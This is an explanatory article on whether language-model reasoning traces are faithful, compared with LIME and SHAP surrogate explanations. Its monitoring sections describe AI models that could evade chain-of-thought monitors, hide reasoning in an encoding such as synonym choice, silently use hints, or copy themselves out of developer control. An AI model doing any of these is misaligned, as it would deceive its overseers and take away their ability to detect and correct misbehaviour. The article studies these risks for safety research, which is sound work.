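# Local surrogate models as an analogy for the faithfulness of chain-of-thought

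## What are local surrogate explanations, reasoning traces and faithfulness?

A local surrogate explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one particular output. Because the model is too complex to read, the person who wants the explanation fits a much simpler model that approximates it on inputs close to the one in question, and reads the simple model instead. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017, and researchers have found faults in both since then. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. People read it for a similar purpose, and AI developers run programs that search it for signs of misbehaviour. In both cases the reader relies on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what produced the model's output.

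*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists both among post-hoc explanations, which are techniques for explaining models that weren't designed to be readable. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners in the paper's survey, 70.6% reported using feature attribution, and 23.5% said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

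### Why explain a single prediction?

Some models need no separate explanation. In a decision tree, for example, every node holds a rule that a person can read. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) points out that it is much harder to tell what a node or layer of a neural network represents, or how it contributes to a prediction.

Choosing a classifier by its accuracy on held-back data can mean picking the one that does worse on new data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of held-back posts right, but an explanation of one prediction showed it relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.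 On a fresh collection of web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after people had removed many of these accidental cues, scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

Explaining one prediction at a time suits the way people use models. A doctor whose software reports flu has to decide about one patient, and it helps to see that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Explaining one prediction is also a more modest goal than explaining the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local fidelity, which means that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input. A feature can matter a great deal near one input and very little overall, or the reverse.

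### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

1. **Describe the input in recognisable pieces.** For text the pieces are words, and for images they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A string of ones and zeros records which pieces are present, so the original input is all ones.
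2. **Perturb.** LIME makes altered copies of the input by switching off random subsets of the pieces. It deletes words or greys out patches.
3. **Query.** It runs the opaque model on every copy and stores the output.
4. **Weight by closeness.** Copies that resemble the original count for more. The copies and their weights together make up the neighbourhood.
5. **Fit.** It fits a linear model to the stored outputs, using only a few of the pieces. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

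In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$f$ is the opaque model, $x$ the original input, $z$ an altered copy and $z'$ its string of ones and zeros. The sum adds up the squared gaps between model and surrogate, weighting each by how close $z$ is to $x$. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weights fall off with it. Changing $\sigma$ can change the explanation. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for surrogates with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and to infinity for all others. Solving this exactly is intractable, so they first select $K$ pieces with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, then refit them by least squares.

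Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits of their design. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express its rule. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing users the result with the explanation.

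When LIME works, it can help the reader a lot. In another experiment, its developers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After LIME highlighted the patches behind each prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experimenters knew the right explanation because they had planted the cue, but users of real models rarely know what the right explanation is.

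### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

SHAP begins with a question from game theory. Several players earn a payout together, so how much of it should go to each? The Shapley value imagines the players joining one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average rise in the payout on joining. For a model, the players are the input features and the payout is the output:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

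$F$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are available. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines $f(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$.

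Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation of a prediction as an "explanation model" with its own outputs. LIME and SHAP both use a linear explanation model, which adds one number per feature to a base value. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one such model has all three of these properties: the base value and feature numbers add up to the original model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the original model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The feature numbers in that explanation model are the Shapley values.

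An exact calculation covers every subset of features, and the count of subsets doubles with each feature added. Kernel SHAP gets at the same numbers by regression. It drops LIME's complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weights with

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. With these weights, the least-squares solution over all subsets is exactly the set of Shapley values, and a sample of subsets gives an estimate. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set, which forces the surrogate to agree with the model at both ends. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and do not in general give Shapley values.

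*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) extends these methods to language models by altering parts of the prompt.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model has two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. The table shows its output for all four inputs, next to the outputs of two surrogates.

| Features | Model | Equal-weight linear fit | Shapley surrogate for (1,1) |
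|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

The linear fit that gives all four inputs equal weight is $g=-\tfrac14+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$. It misses every output by 1/4, so its squared errors add up to 1/4. The squared distances of the outputs from their own mean add up to 3/4. R-squared, the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, is therefore $1-\tfrac{1/4}{3/4}=\tfrac23$. (Giving more weight to inputs near (1,1) would push both slopes up towards 1.)

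The Shapley values here explain the output at (1,1) against a baseline of (0,0), so an absent feature takes the value 0. Adding the first feature before the second leaves the output at 0, so its contribution is 0. Adding it after the second raises the output from 0 to 1, so its contribution is 1. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1/2, and by symmetry the second feature's is also 1/2. Kernel SHAP gives the same values. Its infinite weights on (0,0) and (1,1) fix the base value at 0 and make the two coefficients sum to 1. The remaining inputs, (1,0) and (0,1), have equal weight, so the squared error is smallest when the coefficients are equal.

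The two values of 1/2 correctly show that both features mattered, that they mattered equally, and that they pushed the output up. They don't show that the vault needs both keys to open. A reader who took them at face value would expect one key to open the vault halfway. A vault that opens with either key also gets 1/2 and 1/2 at (1,1), and so does a model that averages the two features. Taking away one key keeps the vault shut only if it needs both, so someone trying to keep it shut needs to know which kind it is.

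### Chains of thought and reasoning models

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate natural-language steps leading to the final output. They obtained one by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt for the model to imitate. In one of their questions, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 with ordinary prompting, but when it had a worked example to follow, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

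Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written steps themselves improved the answers. On grade-school maths problems, a model that wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning, or gave its reasoning after the answer, did about as well as one that answered directly. Models did better when they wrote the steps in words before answering. They called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

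Reasoning models, which followed a few years later, get their long traces from training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an unusually plain case, a model called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, each with reasoning and an answer. A program compared the answer with the known solution, or ran the code against tests, and gave a second reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Nothing graded the reasoning itself. Each output then received a score relative to the other outputs for that question:

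$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, ignoring the marker reward. Training makes each high-scoring output more likely as a whole, including whatever reasoning came before the answer. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

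*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases a safety argument on this kind of training. If rewards depend only on the answer, training does not directly push the trace to look good, and the trace may contain things that developers train final outputs not to show, such as an intent to misbehave. In practice, rewards often depend on the trace too. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language when training the full R1 model. It also added a safety reward that scored the entire response, including the trace.

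### What a monitor does with the text

A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning or actions to detect misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated monitor that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags anything that looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. Some traces are easy to flag because they contain blunt phrases such as "Let's hack". According to *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), the monitor currently inspects a session only after it has run, so the harm may already have happened.

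What a monitor can detect depends on which text it gets. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the raw trace, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation in the user's interface. A summary can omit hesitations and corrections that would have shown how uncertain an answer was, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

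Developers already rely on this kind of reading. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its monitoring system would probably have caught the unsanctioned agent activity in the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident if it had been running at the time. The paper also finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report that their newest models are harder to monitor this way. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Monitorability means how well a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them, and the company has seen no evidence of reasoning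 concealed inside ordinary-looking text.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the vocabulary that most later work uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. When the explanation is itself a model, fidelity is how closely its outputs match the original model's. Some writers, including Lyu and colleagues, use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, but the narrower sense is worth keeping because an explanation can match a model's outputs without reflecting the process that produced them.

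Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to separate faithfulness from plausibility. A printout of all a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it wouldn't convince anyone. If we instead asked people which features they would use and presented their answers as the model's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but unrelated to the model.

A surrogate can also have perfect fidelity without being faithful. One program for the vault could multiply the two features, while another adds them and checks whether the total reaches 2. Their outputs agree on all four inputs, so either program is a surrogate for the other with perfect fidelity, yet each misdescribes the other's calculation. Lyu and colleagues make the same point with sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order using different steps.

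An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words played no part in the prediction. They therefore argue that neither human ratings nor users' success at a task can measure faithfulness.

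Lyu and colleagues note that an odd-looking explanation is also ambiguous, because either the explanation is unfaithful or the model really does work in an odd way. In the newsgroup example, the header words looked like absurd grounds for calling a post atheist, but the classifier did poorly on web pages, which suggests that the explanation was faithful and the classifier was at fault.

For reasoning traces the greater danger is text that looks fine. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that training on huge amounts of human writing, and then on human feedback, makes language models good at plausible explanations without any guarantee of faithful ones. Davies and Bearman list three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful:

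- The model may have settled on the answer already, so that the text only justifies it.
- The model may need to produce the text to get the answer, while the words do not describe the computation that takes place.
- The real reasoning may sit in a hidden code, for example in the choice between synonyms.

Whether the reasoning is correct is a separate question. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a model can need its trace to reach an answer even when the trace's derivation is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) treats a right answer with an error in the reasoning as the most important test for a monitor, because a monitor that can check only conclusions would approve every such case.

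There is still no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and Lyu and colleagues found that researchers mostly define it by whichever test they use. Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer to grade faithfulness rather than give a yes-or-no verdict, because an explanation loses information by simplifying, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would grade it for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and ask whether the grade is high enough for the intended use. By that standard, the vault's two halves are good enough for identifying which features the model used at (1,1) but useless for deciding how many keys to take away.

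## How far is a reasoning trace like a local surrogate model?

Researchers disagree about whether a LIME explanation and a chain of thought are the same kind of explanation. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) classifies LIME and SHAP as post-hoc explanation, but chain of thought as intrinsic interpretability, alongside models that are explainable by design. *From Features to Actions* (2026) treats reasoning traces as post-hoc, as do Moshkovitz and colleagues. The table compares LIME explanations with chains of thought.

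| | Local surrogate (LIME, Kernel SHAP) | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | One output of an opaque model | One answer from a language model |
| For which input | One input and a weighted set of altered copies | One question, with no altered copies |
| Form | A number for each word, patch or feature | Free text of any length |
| Fitted to | The model's outputs on the altered copies | Nothing at the time of writing; earlier training fitted the model to human text and to rewards |
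| Who produces it | An outside procedure | The model itself |
| When | After the output | Before the answer |
| Built-in check | The error left over after fitting | None |

### What a trace lacks

A surrogate has an explicit loss, the number that the fitting procedure minimizes. For the vault, the equal-weight line left a third of the variation unexplained, so the reader could see that two separate effects were a poor description. A trace has no such number, so if a model gives the same answer twice with different arguments, the procedure provides no way to rank one argument as closer to what the model did.

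A language model's pretraining loss favours text that resembles human writing, and reinforcement learning mostly favours right answers. Neither compares the reasoning trace with the computation behind it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that nobody can yet interpret that computation well enough to make the comparison directly. LIME's loss measures only whether the surrogate's outputs agree with the original model's, not whether the surrogate is faithful, but a trace lacks even this weaker check.

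A trace also has no stated neighbourhood. LIME's altered copies and weights fix the set of inputs that the surrogate is supposed to cover, even if the choice of $\sigma$ is debatable. The cafeteria trace (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) covers one question about apples. Most readers will assume that the model would subtract and add in the same way if the cafeteria had started with 24, but the trace doesn't show this. It could look the same whether the model did the sum as written or recognised a familiar problem.

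### The answer comes after the trace

The biggest difference is in the timing. By the time LIME fits its surrogate, the model has already produced the output, and throwing the surrogate away would not change it. A reasoning model writes the trace first and then produces its answer with both the question and the trace in view. For a question $x$, a trace $t$ and an answer $y$,

$$p(t,y\mid x)=p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t)$$

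The first factor is the probability that the model writes this trace, and the second is the probability that it gives this answer after writing it. *CRAFT* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) uses the equation to distinguish traces from LIME and SHAP explanations, which justify an existing prediction and need not reflect the mechanism behind it.

The equation alone doesn't show that the trace affects the answer. It is a rule of probability that holds for any two quantities, and $p(y\mid x)\,p(t\mid x,y)$ would be just as correct. But the model generates the trace before the answer, so the trace can influence it. Whether it does depends on the second factor, $p(y\mid x,t)$.

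Two imaginary models each answer a yes-or-no question after writing a trace, which argues for "yes" 80% of the time and for "no" the rest of the time. The first model always gives the answer its trace argues for. The second answers "yes" with probability 0.8 regardless of its trace. Both answer "yes" 80% of the time, but only the first model's traces affect its answers. Checking whether trace and answer agree would expose the second model, but not a third whose answer is fixed as "yes" once it reads the question, and whose trace always argues for "yes". To find out whether the third model's trace affects its answer, an experimenter has to give it a trace it would not have written, as step interventions do.

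Real models do seem to follow some traces better than others. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) treats $p(y\mid x,t)$ as a quantity to measure, and finds that two small models generally did better on commonsense questions when at least one step in the trace stated a conclusion outright. (This is only a correlation, and easier questions may simply produce more definite traces.)

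Even a trace that affects the answer can be a poor explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Pfau and colleagues trained models to use filler such as rows of dots. The models solved problems that they had failed without the filler. The dots helped to produce the answer, but a reader could not learn from them how the model reached it.

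The first factor can also hide an influence on the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, where the prompt includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model might copy that line into its last step in place of the correct total, 30, and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. The written step does lead to the answer, but the trace leaves out why the model wrote that step.

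Gajjar and Shah's method shows that a model can write its reasoning before its answer and still have learned that reasoning from rationalisations. They trained small models to classify mobile-network traffic, giving their reasons first. To make the training examples, they gave a larger model the measurements and the correct label, and asked for reasoning that justified the label. They then gave a second copy of the larger model the measurements and the reasoning, and kept the example only if the copy recovered the label. This filter doesn't check whether the copy could have found the label from the measurements alone, so an example can pass even if its reasoning contributed nothing.

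### The model writes its own explanation

LIME's errors come largely from its set-up, such as a badly chosen neighbourhood or a linear approximation where the model is nonlinear. Another researcher can rerun it with different settings. By contrast, a model's explanation of itself comes from the same weights as its answer, and training that changes one can also change the other.

Having the model write the explanation also has advantages. A sentence can express the rule that sepia-toned photographs are "retro", which a list of image patches cannot. The model might also be able to report things about its own processing that no outside procedure could find by querying it.

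It is doubtful whether it can do so. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", along with other features for addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one. Barez and colleagues count this as evidence against the faithfulness of chains of thought. But the model gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. The experiment is better evidence about models' accounts of their past behaviour than about the text they write while working.

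Agarwal and colleagues group both kinds of text as self-explanations, along with two others that a model can produce on request: a list of the most important words, and a statement of what change to the input would have changed the output. The list looks much like a LIME explanation, but the model produces it without querying altered copies of the input or fitting a surrogate, the steps that give a LIME explanation its meaning.

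### Would a perfect explanation equal the model?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". An explanation here is a second model meant to replicate most of the first one's behaviour. If it matched the first model's computation completely, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore misrepresent the original for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong has no grounds for trusting it in any of them.

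Rudin also argued that a surrogate can closely match a model's predictions and still use different features. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and that it may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin recommended using models that people can read instead. For reoffending, three rules about age and past crimes predict as accurately as COMPAS.

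The argument is stronger against an explanation of a whole model than against a local one. A local surrogate can match the model exactly near one input and still be much simpler, because it leaves out how the model behaves farther away. The risk is that someone applies it too far from that input.

The first step of the argument fails for a trace, which is one stage in producing one answer, not a second model. It takes no inputs, so it cannot replicate the model's behaviour across inputs, even badly. A reader can follow the cafeteria trace to 9 without the model, but will need the model again for the next question. A trace could therefore be complete and accurate without making the model redundant.

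Rudin's point about the 90% does apply to reasoning traces. If some traces leave out the deciding factor and nothing marks which ones, a patient or defendant who depends on a single trace is in the position Rudin describes. But a safety monitor reads many traces and can be useful without being right about every one. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can work when the developer can easily have the model try again.

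Rudin's remedy is harder to apply to language models, because nobody has found the equivalent of the three rules. Barez and colleagues point to experimental transformers with very few connections, whose inner workings are easier to identify. Matching an ordinary model's abilities would take a much larger network of this kind, and they consider that impractical for now.

### The case against traces as explanations

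Barez and colleagues hold that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Their evidence is mostly about sufficiency. (It would be unnecessary if researchers could explain a model in some other way, for instance from its internal activations.) They set four conditions for a faithful trace:

- Each step is causally relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
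- The answer depends on the stated reasoning rather than on some ulterior factor.
- The trace is complete, in that it discloses every cause that was critical to the answer.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the subject, such as logic or law.

The last condition fits badly with the others. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason incorrectly, and a trace that accurately reported such reasoning would be faithful but unsound.

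Traces are least likely to meet the condition of completeness, which Barez and colleagues attribute to the design of transformers. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and work out the division. A trace is a single sequence of words, so it tends to follow only one of these routes. Much of the evidence for this parallel processing comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B. Following the philosopher Will Fleisher, Barez and colleagues accept an idealised account, which need not record every calculation but must get the important causes right.

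Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Turning parallel computation into sequential prose always loses something, and a hint may still influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it. That seems right, but how much it helps depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking a derivation can tolerate omissions, but someone asking whether a patient's race influenced a diagnosis cannot if the trace omits race.

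Barez and colleagues give three arguments for holding models to a higher standard than people, who also give unfaithful reasons. In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence. Training can separate a model's stated reasoning from its actual reasoning, and people don't normally receive training that does this. Inspecting a model's activations is also ethically acceptable, unlike inspecting a person's thoughts by force.

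Barez and colleagues also tried to measure how many researchers rely on traces as explanations. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, and used GPT-4o to sort them. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they reported that 244 of these built chain of thought into a system or dataset and presented it as a source of interpretability. When they sorted 100 papers by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's on 83%. Their prompt began with the claim that chain of thought is not interpretable, which may have influenced how GPT-4o sorted the papers.

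The 2026 version uses a stricter definition, counting a paper only if its central claims would fail if traces were unfaithful. Of the 217 papers (21.7%) that met this definition, 186 relied on traces in their methods and 31 for safety or deployment. The share for autonomous vehicles and robots fell sharply, from 17 of 27 in the first count to 14 of 37 in the second, while the share for medicine changed little, from 16 of 42 to 14 of 35. Both counts measure how many papers rely on traces, not how many are wrong, since traces may be faithful on the tasks that some of these papers deal with. Neither count covers papers written after June 2025.

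### The case for traces as working memory

Korbak and colleagues start from how information moves through a transformer. While the model processes one token (a word or part of a word), information can pass only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a later layer's result in an earlier layer, the model has to write the result down as text and read it back in. A long series of steps that each depend on the one before must therefore pass through the chain of thought.

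They derive from this what they call the externalised reasoning property. Its first part is that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and its second is that people can, by default, understand what it writes there. The first part follows from the architecture. The second depends on models' tendency, learned from human text, to use words as people do, and nothing in the architecture stops a model from giving words other meanings. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy task even though it could succeed without doing so.

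In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper limits on opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest run of dependent operations, such as additions and multiplications, between two points that a person can read. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the limit is 11,662 operations per token at the model's maximum input length. If a model passed its internal vectors back to itself instead of words, the limit would grow in proportion to the number of thinking steps, so 1,000 unreadable steps would raise it about a thousandfold.

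These figures are limits on what a model could do silently, and are weak evidence of what it actually does. Many easy tasks fit within 11,662 operations. The limits also depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its limit is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret what it carries from one pass to the next, and 1.1 times if they can.

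Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a readable token is only a snapshot of part of the computation, far from an explanation of the algorithm. Similarly, a page of rough working records the intermediate results but may not explain the method. Models that imitate human reasoning often write out the method too, but the argument from working memory doesn't guarantee that they will.

Emmons and colleagues conclude that a trace is a necessary part of the model's computation when the task is hard enough, but may be a rationalisation unconnected to how the model got its answer when the task is easy. They therefore score traces only on hard tasks that the model solved, since the necessary reasoning must have taken place in those cases. An automated rater scores each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed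 to reach the answer). Five reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 97% and 100% of the maximum for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage.

Coverage is the closest thing a trace has to a surrogate's fidelity score. But coverage measures only whether the text leads to one answer, while fidelity measures how well a surrogate matches the model on many inputs. Emmons and colleagues also distinguish coverage from faithfulness, because a reader could reach the answer from the trace even if the model reached it another way.

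Computation and rationalisation can have different effects inside a model. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen 3-4B safe and unsafe requests for music playlists, inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning, and tracked an internal signal related to safety. The signal shifted for several steps in the cases they called hard, but only slightly and briefly in the easy ones. However, they had classed a case as hard if errors in the reasoning damaged the model's performance. The result therefore shows that the internal signal matches the outward behaviour, not that difficult questions produce genuine reasoning.

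A single trace can also reflect only part of how a model reaches its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier work by Dutta and colleagues, who found models using a shortcut and following the written steps at the same time. The two routes met in the later layers.

The two papers, which share Yoshua Bengio as an author, disagree less than their titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete, and the 2026 version of the paper by Barez and colleagues recommends keeping chain of thought for both monitoring and communication, where the 2025 abstract mentioned only communication. Their arguments also concern different aspects of the transformer architecture. Barez and colleagues emphasise that a transformer does a lot of computation in parallel, none of which has to appear in the text, while Korbak and colleagues emphasise that it can do only a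 little in sequence without writing something down.

If both are right, traces should usually show the intermediate results of a long derivation but often miss influences that take effect in a single step, such as a hint or a prejudice. A monitor would then be more likely to catch a plan that takes many steps to work out than a biased judgement. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require such planning. They leave open whether all of them do, and expect the number of dangerous actions that need little reasoning to grow as people give AI systems more high-stakes work.

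## Does the explanation name what moved the answer?

One way to test whether an explanation names the real cause of an output is to plant a cause and check whether the explanation identifies it, as LIME's developers did with the snow behind the wolves. Researchers have since run stricter tests of this kind on feature attributions. The hint test applies the same method to reasoning traces and has become a common way to measure their faithfulness.

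### Planting a feature in the data

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on two kinds of classifier that people can read directly, sparse logistic regression and decision trees. They trained each to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, using at most ten words from any one review. Because they knew which words the classifier had used, they could count how many appeared in a ten-word explanation. LIME found over 90% of them on average, for both classifiers and both sets of reviews. A cruder method, which removes the most influential word, then the next, did much worse on the trees, because removing one word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

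This was an easy test. If a tree used four words and LIME listed those four plus six others, LIME would still score 100%, because the measure doesn't penalize extra words. Logistic regression is also close to the linear form that LIME fits.

Nobody can read off which features a neural network used. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) addressed this by changing the data. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the originals could predict them. Then they made the same kind of alteration to every picture with a positive label, such as adding a watermark, blurring it or shifting its hue. A network that scores well on such data must be using the alteration. They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them classified more than 95% of new pictures correctly.

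A good explanation of these networks should put almost all its weight on the region that the alteration affects. Zhou and colleagues measured the share as

$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score that the explanation gives to pixel $i$, $F$ is the affected region and $D$ is the number of pixels. They tried five methods, including LIME and SHAP, and none came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best. It put 69% of its weight on the affected region, which on average covered 40% of the picture, so random scores would have earned 40%. Nearly a third of SHAP's weight fell on parts of the picture that held no information about the label.

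The methods often found a watermark more easily than its absence. When a network outputs "negative" because there is no watermark, LIME cannot reveal this by switching off a patch. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with faint ones.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier got over 97% right. Its attention weights are internal numbers that people sometimes read as importance scores. The articles received 8.6% of the total weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The paper recommends that before explaining a real model, people train one that is bound to use a known feature and check that the explanation method finds it.

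### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In the tests above, the person scoring the explanation knows the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users choosing between two classifiers, but these users could recognise every artificial feature on sight. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user does not already suspect such features.

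They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to pictures from other classes switched the prediction to the class trained with it more than 85% of the time. Networks whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time served as normal ones for comparison. They generated explanations with four gradient-based attribution methods (not LIME or SHAP), a ranking of influential training examples, and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

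When a picture contained the tag, the attribution methods highlighted it even for networks that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each explanation by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the dog photographs, the four methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for networks that didn't. A highlighted tag was therefore very weak evidence that the network was using it. The background blur was even harder to detect, and the attribution methods and TCAV struggled to reveal it even when the experimenters tested for it directly.

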